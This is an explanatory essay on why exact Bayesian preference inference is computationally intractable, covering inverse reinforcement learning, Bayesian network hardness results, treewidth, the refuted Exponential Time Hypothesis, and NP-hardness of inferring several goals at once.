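# Why exact preference inference is intractable, and what the approximations get wrong

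## What ideal preference inference would be, and what makes a problem intractable

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they do or say. In machine learning it is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns numbers to outcomes or actions to represent what someone wants, and looks for behaviour that scores well. The inverse task is to infer the reward function from behaviour. Psychologists who study how people read each other's goals call much the same task inverse planning, and ask which goals would have led a planner to act as the person did.

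Inferring a person's preferences from their behaviour is hard for two unrelated reasons. The possible preferences are too numerous to check one by one. Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to preferences, because people make mistakes, forget things and act on false beliefs.

### The ideal

With unlimited computing, the right procedure is short enough to write on a card. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a standard form in 2007. It begins with a prior, P(R), the probability of each reward function R before anyone has watched the person. It adds a likelihood model, P(D | R), the probability that someone with reward function R would behave in the observed way D. Bayes' rule combines them:

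P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each reward function given the observed behaviour. P(D) is the sum of the numerator over every possible R, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The assistant then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the posterior.

The likelihood model carries all the psychology, and the usual choice is the Boltzmann formula:

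P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(β Q(s, a′)) over all available actions a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action.

Suppose a kitchen has tea in the left cupboard and coffee in the right. For someone who wants tea, opening the left cupboard has a Q of 2 and opening the right has a Q of 1, since opening the wrong one wastes only a moment. With β = 1, the formula gives a probability of exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 0.73, that the person opens the left cupboard. With β = 0 the probability is 0.5, and with β = 5 it is more than 0.99. For someone who wants coffee, the Q values swap, so the probability of opening the left cupboard at β = 1 is about 0.27.

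Now an assistant sees a colleague open the left cupboard. The colleague drinks coffee most days, so the prior is 0.3 for tea and 0.7 for coffee. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.219 for tea and 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.189 for coffee. Dividing each by their sum gives a posterior of 0.54 for tea and 0.46 for coffee, so this single observation makes tea slightly more likely than coffee.

Suppose the right drink earns a reward of 10, the wrong drink earns -10, and asking first subtracts 2. Making tea straight away has an expected reward of about 0.8, while asking and then making the right drink earns 8, so the assistant should ask. An assistant that kept only a point estimate, its single best guess, would treat tea as certain and expect a reward of 10 from making it, so it would never ask and would bring the wrong drink 46% of the time.

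An assistant that can still learn about the person needs the full posterior, not just the average reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the best expected performance is the one that is optimal for the average reward function, but their result assumes that the assistant will learn nothing further about the person. In the kitchen, the assistant can learn more by asking a question. If it planned with the average alone, it would count only the question's penalty of 2 and go straight to the kettle.

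Even ideal inference can leave doubt about an agent's preferences. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which a high reward at any one of three states explains the same behaviour. An exact posterior correctly spreads its probability over all three, because the evidence supports each of them.

### States, plans and beliefs

Computing the Q in the Boltzmann formula requires solving a planning problem, and the standard model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in, and it tries to maximise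 the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards discounted. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

Value iteration is one way to find the best policy. It computes the best achievable value with one step to go, uses that to compute the best value with two steps to go, and continues until the values converge.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent gets observations that depend on the state instead of seeing the state itself. It keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares. The third from the left is a recognisable goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a probability of one third on each of the identical squares. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does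 not see the goal. Its belief, from left to right, becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so it is now fairly sure it is at the eastern end.

In preference inference, the hidden part of the state is what the person wants. The 0.54 for tea is a belief state, and asking "tea or coffee?" is an action that is useful for the information it reveals. POMDPs can handle questions like any other action because, as Kaelbling and colleagues stress, the framework treats changing the world and gathering information the same way. But a complete plan has to cover every belief the agent might come to hold, and there are infinitely many. A machine faces this kind of problem in an assistance game, where it shares a reward function with a person and only the person knows what that function is.

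### Where the cost comes from

The kitchen example had two hypotheses. Suppose instead that a person may or may not have each of k separate goals. Each combination of goals is a hypothesis, so there are 2^k hypotheses. Each additional goal doubles the number, so ten goals give 1,024 hypotheses and thirty give about 1.07 billion.

Computing the likelihood of each hypothesis also requires Q-values, and computing those requires planning. Ramachandran and Amir call finding the optimal Q-function for a single candidate reward "an expensive operation". *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes a system that infers goals exactly, but only by searching for an optimal plan for each goal on its list. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) calls computing an optimal plan for every possible goal "deeply intractable" outside the simplest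 domains. At one second per plan, planning for a billion hypotheses would take about 32 years.

Computing a single plan can take a lot of computation too. Value iteration is quick when there are few states, but a state is often a list of facts. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on adventure games whose states record facts such as whether the player has a key and whether a door is locked. Thirty such yes-or-no facts again make about a billion states.

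P(D) is the sum over every hypothesis. It cancels out of the ratio when we compare two reward functions, but we need it to calculate how probable either one is. When rewards can be any real number, the sum becomes an integral, and according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the posterior has an exact formula only in "a few special cases".

A problem with a huge number of possibilities can still be easy. A deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 orders, but anyone can sort one in a few minutes because sorting does not require checking every order. If each of the thirty goals affected a separate part of the person's behaviour, an observer could consider them one at a time and score sixty possibilities instead of a billion. Computational complexity theory addresses whether such a shortcut always exists.

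### Hard problems and what "hard" means

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow introduces the subject by imagining that someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. If the group size k is part of the input, variations on this problem cover most of the complexity classes that matter for preference inference.

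| Class | What is in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that some algorithm always solves in polynomial time, meaning at most about n^c steps for input size n and a fixed c | Are these k people all friends with each other? |
| NP | Yes-or-no problems where a proposed solution is quick to check | Do any k people in the network all know each other? |
| #P | Counting the solutions to an NP problem | How many such groups are there? |
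| PP | Asking whether more than half of the candidates are solutions | Do most groups of k people qualify? |
| PSPACE | Problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take | Two players take turns claiming people, and whoever first holds k mutual friends wins. Can the first player force a win? |
| Undecidable | Problems that no algorithm answers correctly on every input, given any amount of time and memory | Will this program ever stop? |

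Finding a single goal that explains the behaviour well enough is a search, like the problem in the NP row. Computing a posterior probability is more like counting, because it adds up contributions from all the hypotheses. Planning against an uncertain future resembles the game. Changing the details of a problem can easily move it from one class to another. In *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (Computational Complexity, 2026), William Gasarch notes that deciding whether a player can get to a given level of Super Mario Brothers is in NP and as hard as any problem in NP, while other versions of Super Mario Brothers are as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and some are undecidable.

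Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction is a quick translation that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, gives the example that a fast way to tell whether a subway route can visit every station exactly once would also provide a fast way to tell whether three colours are enough for any given map, and vice versa. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. To show that preference inference is NP-hard, a theorist takes an arbitrary logic puzzle and constructs an imaginary person whose behaviour has a good explanation exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always infer such people's preferences quickly could then solve all the puzzles quickly.

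Nobody has proved that the puzzles lack a fast solution. Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026. Fortnow believes the two differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In November 2026 Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the question. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not settle P versus NP, and that nobody knows whether #P problems can be solved in polynomial time.

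In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard logic puzzle, needs time that grows like 2^(cn) for n variables and some fixed c above zero. So "NP-hard" is no longer a reason to assume that a problem needs fully exponential time. The refutation has changed nothing in practice so far. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the algorithm behind it offers nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input larger than that.

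Hardness is also a statement about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm for a hard problem is fast on all inputs, but the slow inputs may be rare or common. Mole gives the example of Tetris, where the hardness proof encodes logic puzzles as sequences of blocks that look nothing like the random ones players get. Similarly, a hardness theorem about goals may depend on very unusual people. Determining whether the cases that actually turn up are hard requires a claim about which cases those are, and Mole says theorems of that sort are much harder to prove. Accepting an approximate answer may also make a problem easier, though for some problems approximating is as hard as solving exactly.

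Fixed-parameter tractability describes more specifically what makes an input slow to solve. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable when some algorithm solves it in f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the size of the input, k is a named feature of it, and c does not depend on k. Only growth in k can then make the number of steps grow faster than a polynomial. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2^k × n steps needs about a million. One that takes n^k steps, roughly the number needed to try every group of k friends, needs 10^30. For preference inference, k might be the number of goals a person has at once, or the treewidth of a network, which measures how far it is from being a tree.

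A fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) problem can still be impractical to solve. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding a small set of k variables that, once fixed, leaves a logic formula with an easy, tree-like structure. Its running time is linear in the length of the formula but doubly exponential in k. Ignoring constants, the factor that depends on k is 256 at k = 3 and over four billion at k = 5.

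### Two kinds of error

Every practical system replaces ideal inference with something that takes less computation, and it makes mistakes. Computational errors would vanish if the same model were solved exactly, while modelling errors would remain because the likelihood model or the set of hypotheses is wrong.

A computational error can arise when an observer tries to guess which word someone is spelling by stacking lettered blocks. According to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the computation needed for exact inference grows only in proportion to the number of possible goals, but 9 to 11 blocks can already spell between 150 and 800 English words. The paper suggests that people instead sample a few plausible completions of the letters stacked so far. Suppose an observer sees "n" placed on "g", thinks of "song", "king" and "long", and weighs those three correctly. If the word is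 "wing", the observer has given the correct answer a probability of zero, an error that drawing more samples would fix.

The kitchen example can show a modelling error. A new colleague wants coffee, but the coffee in her old office was on the left, so for three mornings she reaches for the left cupboard first. The assistant applies Bayes' rule correctly, using the same prior and β = 1, and its probability for tea rises from 0.30 to 0.90. A faster computer would give the same result, and more mornings of the same habit would push the probability higher.

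The Boltzmann formula allows only for mistakes that *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* calls "non-systematic deviations from optimality". Random errors tend to average out as observations accumulate, but errors caused by habits and false beliefs do not. The usual assumption of near-optimal behaviour fails when a person is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead models someone who improves over time, and finds that an observer can provably recover the preferences in some settings, but that no such guarantee is possible in others.

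The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart in a finished system. For example, a designer who lists ten possible goals because inference over a thousand would take too long has made a modelling error to save computation. More computing power will not correct it unless someone also adds the other 990 goals.

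## Bayesian networks: when approximating is as hard as solving exactly

A Bayesian network is a compact record of how uncertain variables depend on one another. Each variable is a node in a graph, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends directly on the first. The arrows never form a loop. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and every node has a table giving the probability of its values for each combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any complete assignment of values. A full list of probabilities for thirty yes-or-no variables has about a billion entries, but if no variable has more than three parents, the tables need at most 240.

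A small network extends the kitchen example. A colleague is tired on 40% of mornings. She wants coffee on 90% of tired mornings and 50% of other mornings, and tea the rest of the time. She opens the right-hand cupboard, where the coffee is, with probability 0.73 if she wants coffee and 0.27 if she wants tea. The arrows run from tiredness to the drink she wants, and from that drink to the cupboard she opens.

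The most common task is to compute a posterior probability for one variable given some observations. For example, if she opens the right-hand cupboard, the probability that she wants coffee is 0.84. Another task is to find the most probable explanation, which is the most likely combination of values for all the unobserved variables. In this example, that combination is that she is tired and wants coffee, with probability 0.46. The two tasks can give conflicting answers. The probability that she is tired is only 0.48, so the most probable explanation includes a claim that is probably false.

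A third task, usually called MAP, is to find the most likely values of some unobserved variables after summing over the rest. An assistant faces this task if it wants the best guess about several goals and doesn't need to infer moods. According to *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015), MAP is harder than the other two tasks because it combines a search over explanations with a sum that is itself hard to compute.

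### What the hardness theorems rule out

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing posterior probabilities exactly is NP-hard. One way to see why is to turn a logic formula with n yes-or-no variables into a network. Each variable becomes a node with no parents and a probability of 1/2. Each AND, OR and NOT becomes a node whose table copies the operator's truth table, so the last node is true exactly when the whole formula is. The probability that the last node is true is then the number of solutions divided by 2^n.

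Deciding whether that probability is above zero is NP-hard, because it amounts to deciding whether the formula has a solution. Deciding whether it is above one half is a PP problem, and computing it exactly amounts to counting the solutions, which is a #P problem. These links hold in general. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, cite proofs that some versions of inference are PP-complete and others #P-complete, meaning they belong to those classes and are as hard as any problem in them.

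The last node's probability is easy to estimate with a small absolute error. If we flip a coin for each variable, evaluate the formula, and repeat this 10,000 times, the fraction of true results will be within 0.01 of the right answer about 95% of the time. But guaranteeing a bound on relative error, such as being within a factor of two, is as hard as solving the formula, because it requires distinguishing a probability of 0 from a probability of 1 in 2^n.

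Observations make even absolute error hard to control. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a posterior probability to within any fixed error below 1/2 is NP-hard. Suppose a fast algorithm were always accurate to within 0.49. We could use it to estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given the observation that the formula is true. If that variable is true in every solution, the correct probability is 1 and the estimate is at least 0.51. If it is false in every solution, the estimate is at most 0.49. If there are solutions of both kinds, either value works. So if the formula has a solution, it still has one after we set the variable to true when the estimate is above 1/2 and to false otherwise. Repeating this for each variable, with the earlier choices added as observations, finds a complete solution.

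An algorithm that answers 0.5 to every question is never wrong by more than 0.5. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on all networks.

Similar results hold for the most probable explanation. Solomon Shimony proved in 1994 that finding it is NP-hard. An approximate explanation could be good in several different senses, and Kwisthout works through them:

| What an approximation might promise | Version that no fast algorithm can guarantee | Unless |
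|---|---|---|
| A probability close to the best | Within any constant factor of the best explanation's probability | P = NP |
| A resemblance to the best explanation | The right value for even one variable | P = NP |
| A high rank | A place among the m most probable explanations, for any fixed m | P = NP |
| A good chance of being the best | A chance of success clearly above one half | NP problems have fast randomised algorithms |

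Ashraf Abdelbar and Sandra Hedetniemi (1998) proved the result about constant factors. It holds even when every variable is yes-or-no, no variable has more than three parents, and there are no observations.

Kwisthout proved the result about rank by adding to the network an m-way switch that is set at random and affects nothing else. Every explanation then has m equally probable copies, one for each setting of the switch, so copies of the best explanation fill the top m places. An algorithm that could always find an explanation in the top m would therefore find the best one.

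### The dispute over "tractable approximation"

Many cognitive scientists model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner, as in inverse planning models. Critics object that brains cannot solve NP-hard problems in the time available, and defenders usually answer that brains approximate.

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, argue that calling a computation approximate does not make it feasible, because approximating the most probable explanation is also NP-hard. They accept that sampling programs often give good answers quickly, but they attribute this to researchers running the programs on inputs that happen to be easy, while the published models cover all inputs. They want modellers to say what makes the inputs easy and then prove that inference is fast under that restriction. In some restricted domains exact inference is also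 fast, so approximation is unnecessary.

Nick Chater, Adam Sanborn, Thomas Griffiths and others defend approximation by sampling. On their view, a mind draws a few hypotheses, with more probable ones coming up more often, and acts on those instead of calculating a posterior. Such a mind has to do well enough only in the situations it meets, so a theorem about the worst possible network doesn't refute their view. In *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016), Sanborn and Chater argued that small samples would produce well-known human errors, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

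Whether sampling works depends partly on how surprising the observations are. The simplest sampler draws imaginary people from the prior, simulates their behaviour, and keeps those who act as the real person did. If one in fifty matches, 5,000 attempts produce about 100 matches, enough to estimate a probability to within about 0.1. But if only one combination of thirty yes-or-no goals can explain the behaviour, and all combinations were equally likely beforehand, a single match takes about a billion attempts. More sophisticated samplers move step by step towards better explanations, which helps when a partly right explanation fits better than an entirely wrong one, but not when every combination except the right one fits equally badly.

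The other factor is how much more probable the best explanation is than its rivals. Suppose there are only two candidates and the sampler draws from the exact posterior. If the better one has a probability of 0.6, the majority among about 100 samples will identify it 98% of the time. If it has a probability of 0.501, the same reliability takes about a million samples.

Kwisthout later proved that, for a restricted version of MAP, a randomised sampling algorithm can be efficient whenever the best explanation is probable enough, even in networks where exact methods are slow. He also cites experiments in which approximate algorithms estimated posteriors reasonably well in networks too complex for exact computation.

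Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij are right that approximation does not make a model tractable in general. Sampling theorists point out that minds don't need a general guarantee, but this does not refute the claim, and they still have to explain which situations people meet and why inference is easy in them. But the hardness theorems do not show that minds cannot be approximately Bayesian. Kwisthout and colleagues say plainly that they do not claim this, and they see "great potential" in Bayesian models.

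An engineer building an assistant has an extra reason to care about the worst case, because a sampler that has missed the right explanation can return the same kind of answer as one that has found it. The error comes from too little computation, but the assistant may have no way to tell that it needs more samples.

### Treewidth

The best-known way to make inference fast is to restrict the shape of the network. Suppose a colleague wants either tea or coffee each morning, and which one depends only on what she wanted the morning before. Over thirty mornings there are about a billion possible histories, but an observer can find the probability of coffee on the last day without listing them. The observer keeps two running totals, one for the probability of all histories so far that end in tea and one for those that end in coffee. Updating them takes four multiplications a morning, or 116 for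 the whole month. If the observer also takes into account which cupboard she opened, each morning takes two more multiplications.

If the last morning's drink also depends on the first morning's, the observer has to remember the first drink throughout. This requires four running totals, and each update takes eight multiplications. Treewidth is roughly the number of variables the calculation must keep track of at once, which is one for the chain and two for the loop.

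The formal definition of treewidth starts with the "moralised" graph, which is made by joining every pair of variables that share a child and then dropping the direction of the arrows. The variables then go into overlapping groups, called bags, which are linked in a tree. Every pair joined in this graph must appear together in some bag, and the bags containing any given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width possible. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag give the example of four variables joined in a ring. Two bags are enough, one with variables 1, 2 and 3 and the other with 1, 3 and 4, so the treewidth is 2.

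The standard exact method, the junction-tree algorithm, works through the bags one at a time and passes running totals between them. For n yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, it takes roughly n × 2^(w+1) steps, so inference is fixed-parameter tractable with treewidth as the parameter. At a treewidth of 20 the largest bag needs a table of about two million rows, and at 40 it needs about two trillion. Replacing the sums with maximums finds the most probable explanation in about the same time. Low treewidth is not enough to make MAP tractable, however. Kwisthout notes that MAP stays NP-hard for yes-or-no variables even in networks that have no loops when the arrows' directions are ignored.

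Preference inference can easily produce a large treewidth. If thirty goals all influence one action, they are parents of the same node, so moralising joins every pair of them. The goals and the action then form a single bag of 31 variables, which gives a treewidth of 30.

The problem can disappear when each table depends only on how many parents are true, as it would if the action depended on how many of the goals it served. *Bayesian Inference in Treewidth-Bounded Graphical Models Without Indegree Constraints* (Rosenkrantz, Marathe and colleagues, 2014) gives an algorithm for such tables that skips the moralising step. The network of thirty goals and one action then has a treewidth of 1, and the running time grows no faster than the fifth power of the number of variables. If the tables can follow any concisely described rule, inference is #P-hard even for tree-shaped networks.

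### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

Small treewidth is enough to make inference fast. It is harder to determine whether small treewidth is also necessary, and the best-known answer relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag turned constraint puzzles, such as colouring a map so that neighbouring regions differ, into Bayesian networks. The network for a map has a node for every region, a node for every border to check that the two colours differ, and a chain of AND nodes that combines the checks. They laid the chain along the puzzle's tree of bags, which raises the treewidth by at most three. A single AND node with every check as a parent could have made the treewidth very large. The last AND node has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

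Dániel Marx had already shown that an algorithm much faster than the known ones on puzzles of large treewidth would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The construction extended his result to Bayesian networks. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks of size N and treewidth w can have a running time in which the exponent of N grows more slowly than w / log w. The junction-tree algorithm is therefore close to the best possible.

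The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a 3-SAT formula with n variables has a solution, and counts the solutions. The main factor in its running time is 2^(c · n log log n / √(log n)), where c is a constant. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that also counts solutions; an internal Claude model found its core on October 16 with no human input. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page refutation (Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

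The theorem of Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag is still true, but it no longer rules out a sufficiently fast inference algorithm, because the hypothesis that such an algorithm would refute has now been refuted. The same goes for Kwisthout's extension of the theorem to approximations judged by probability, resemblance or rank, and for some lower bounds on planning in POMDPs. The refutation doesn't show that a faster inference algorithm exists, since, as Computational Complexity points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. It is again an open question whether anything can beat the junction-tree algorithm by a wide margin on networks of large treewidth.

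The theorems of Cooper, Dagum and Luby, Shimony, and Abdelbar and Hedetniemi do not depend on the hypothesis. Their reductions are unconditional, and they rule out a fast algorithm if P ≠ NP. The result about randomised search for the best explanation needs the closely related assumption that NP problems have no fast randomised algorithms. The new algorithms take subexponential time, which is still far slower than polynomial time, so they do not contradict either assumption. The proofs that small treewidth makes inference fast need no unproven assumption.

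In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008) also supported a weaker form of the claim that small treewidth is necessary, using a different argument. They studied undirected networks of yes-or-no variables, with a table of weights on each edge, and asked whether inference might stay easy on some special family of graphs as its treewidth grows. They started with planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges and on which inference is already hard. Any planar graph can be produced from a large enough square grid, and any such grid from a graph of large enough treewidth, by deleting nodes and edges and merging neighbours. Suitable weights can imitate each of those operations, so an algorithm that was fast on the special family would be fast on all planar graphs.

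Their argument made two assumptions. The first is that NP problems cannot be solved quickly even with a different algorithm for every input length, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The second, the grid-minor hypothesis, is that the treewidth needed to guarantee a grid grows only polynomially with the grid's size. Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy proved the second in work published in 2014, so only the first is still an assumption. Under it, no family of graphs lets inference time grow only polynomially with treewidth. The paper's sharper, exponential bounds, which used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no longer stand. Inference is still tractable when the treewidth w grows only logarithmically with the number of variables, because 2^w then grows polynomially.

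Rosenkrantz and colleagues show that inference is #P-hard when treewidth has no limit, even when the tables depend only on how many parents are true. Some networks of large treewidth are therefore hard, but a particular family of them might still be easy, so the result is not another proof that bounded treewidth is necessary.

Combining two earlier results gives another replacement for the lost bound. A table in *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* (Kwisthout and Bodlaender, 2009) lists a theorem by Martin Grohe about the same constraint puzzles. The theorem assumes only that finding k mutual friends in a network is not fixed-parameter tractable. Using it in place of Marx's theorem shows that no general algorithm can keep the exponent of N fixed as treewidth grows, but does not establish how quickly the exponent must rise. Grohe's assumption used to follow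 from the Exponential Time Hypothesis and has lost that support, but nobody has refuted the assumption itself.

People who use Bayesian networks can still compute exactly when the treewidth is small, but still have to sample or simplify when it is large. OpenAI's algorithm saves time through the factor log log n / √(log n), which shrinks very slowly as the number of variables, n, grows. With logarithms to base 2, the factor is 0.97 for a million variables and 0.75 for 2^64, before counting the constant that multiplies it. Szeider's exhaustive-search threshold of 2^131071 variables applies to the faster version in the paper's appendix. For the version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables.

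## Inferring several goals from a person's actions

A model for inferring goals from actions is a Bayesian network with a chain of situations and actions, and arrows from the person's goals to the actions. The best-known models of this kind have a small treewidth because they allow the person only one goal at a time. If the person may pursue several goals at once, finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard.

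### Three versions of inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman walking down the street who stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to a single destination. She may have changed her mind about her destination. Or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for her next stop. Baker and colleagues built a version of inverse planning around each explanation.

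All three versions model movement through a maze as an MDP. The moving figure receives a penalty for every step until it reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest path. The figure chooses its steps by the Boltzmann formula, and Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over goals.

In the fixed-goal version, the figure heads for one place throughout, so only noise, meaning a low β, can explain a detour. In the changing-goal version, it may switch to a different goal after any step, with a probability the modeller sets. In the subgoal version, it may visit another place on the way to its final goal. Baker and colleagues compared all three with a rule of thumb that uses only the latest move and picks the goal the figure moved towards.

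In the first experiment, 16 people watched "aliens" move around a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap. When an alien went around such a wall, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien bound for B would have gone through the gap. If the alien then turned towards B, participants quickly switched to rating B as more likely. The fixed-goal version still gave A a higher probability, because all the earlier steps were evidence against B.

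In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on that path. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths that one alien had taken to the same goal. They then judged whether, from a new starting point, the alien would go directly to the goal or pass through a place where it might have had a subgoal.

The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and the participants' average ratings.

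| Version | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal version did worst in all three experiments. In the third it always predicted the direct route, even after several paths had bent at the same spot. The changing-goal version also failed there, because it treated each bend as a change of goal and so predicted more changes.

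The first experiment is weak evidence that people do anything as elaborate as inverse planning, since the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best version. The best version did better mainly on a few animations in which the latest move fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier steps could distinguish them. The third experiment is more convincing because people's predictions depended on the size and consistency of the alien's detours, as the subgoal version predicts. But averaged ratings cannot show how any one person reached an answer.

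### Why several goals at once are hard

Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, asked whether this kind of inference would still be feasible outside a maze. It is feasible for the three original versions. Each bag in the tree needs only the current situation, the next one, the action between them and one to three goal variables, so it holds four, five or six variables, depending on the version, however long the path is. The proofs published with the paper give these numbers as the treewidths, but the width is the size of the largest bag minus one. The correct values are therefore three, four and five, as Blokpoel (2010) gives them in a master's thesis with the same title.

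These results assume that the probability of each action under each goal is known. Computing those probabilities requires planning, which takes little computation in a maze of 153 squares but may take a lot elsewhere.

In the thesis's example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble. She watches him search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and happily eat a candy bar, and she infers that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. None of the three versions can represent two goals at once, unless each combination of goals is treated as a separate value of a single goal variable. The number of values then doubles with each additional yes-or-no goal.

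Blokpoel and colleagues instead gave each goal its own variable and let every action depend on any of them. The task is to find the most probable combination of goals, given all the situations and actions. They proved it NP-hard by a reduction from 3-SAT, and they illustrate it with a formula that has two clauses:

(G1 or not G2 or not G3) and (G3 or G4 or not G5)

The translation into a person with goals has four steps.

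1. Each variable becomes a goal that the person either has or lacks, with a prior probability of 1/2. Five goals give 32 combinations.
2. Each clause becomes an action. The person takes action 1 exactly when she has goal 1, lacks goal 2 or lacks goal 3. She takes action 2 exactly when she has goal 3, has goal 4 or lacks goal 5.
3. The situations keep score. The first is "true", and each later one is true exactly when the situation and action before it were both true.
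4. The observer sees the person take both actions, and sees that every situation is true.

This behaviour has a probability of 0 under any combination of goals that breaks a clause, and a probability of 1 under every other combination. Action 1 rules out the four combinations in which she has goals 2 and 3 but not goal 1. Action 2 rules out the four in which she has goal 5 but neither goal 3 nor goal 4. The other 24 combinations all satisfy the formula, and each has a probability of 1/24.

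So an observer who finds a most probable combination has solved the formula. The same translation works for any 3-SAT formula and is quick because each action needs arrows from only three goals and its table has only eight rows. If the formula has no solution, no combination explains the behaviour, and checking the observer's answer against the clauses shows this.

The theorem shows that the shape of the network is not enough to make inference fast. But the person in the proof never makes a mistake, and their actions follow arbitrary rules that no planner would produce.

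### What makes the inference fast

The problem is still hard when each goal has only two possible values, as in the proof. Watching the person for longer does not help in general either, because a hard case stays hard after any number of extra actions that reveal nothing about her goals.

Blokpoel and colleagues also argue that inference stays hard when the observer sees just one action, because a single action can encode the whole formula. Their argument requires a short rule for how the action depends on the goals. A full table for thirty goals would have about a billion rows, and an observer with time to read it would also have time to find the best combination of goals.

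Having few goals does make inference easier. Blokpoel and colleagues only sketch the proof, arguing that treewidth grows with the number of goals and "postulating" that nothing else makes the problem hard. A direct count supports them when each goal is a single variable. The observer sees every situation and action, so scoring one combination of goal values takes one table lookup per action. With 100 actions, trying every combination takes about 100,000 lookups for ten yes-or-no goals and about 100 billion for thirty.

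The number of values each goal can take also matters. Three goals with a thousand possible values each have a billion combinations, about as many as thirty yes-or-no goals. The thesis says that having few goals is enough to make inference tractable, however many values each can take, but its proofs assume a fixed limit on the number of values. The later journal version is *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2013). According to *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017), the journal version proves that inference is fixed-parameter tractable when there are few goals with few values each, and that having few goals is not enough by itself.

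The other helpful condition is that the best combination is very probable. An observer can then consider the goals one at a time and drop any partial combination whose probability falls below, say, 0.3. No more than three can remain at any stage, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. Zeppi and Blokpoel report that the proof also requires each goal to have few possible values.

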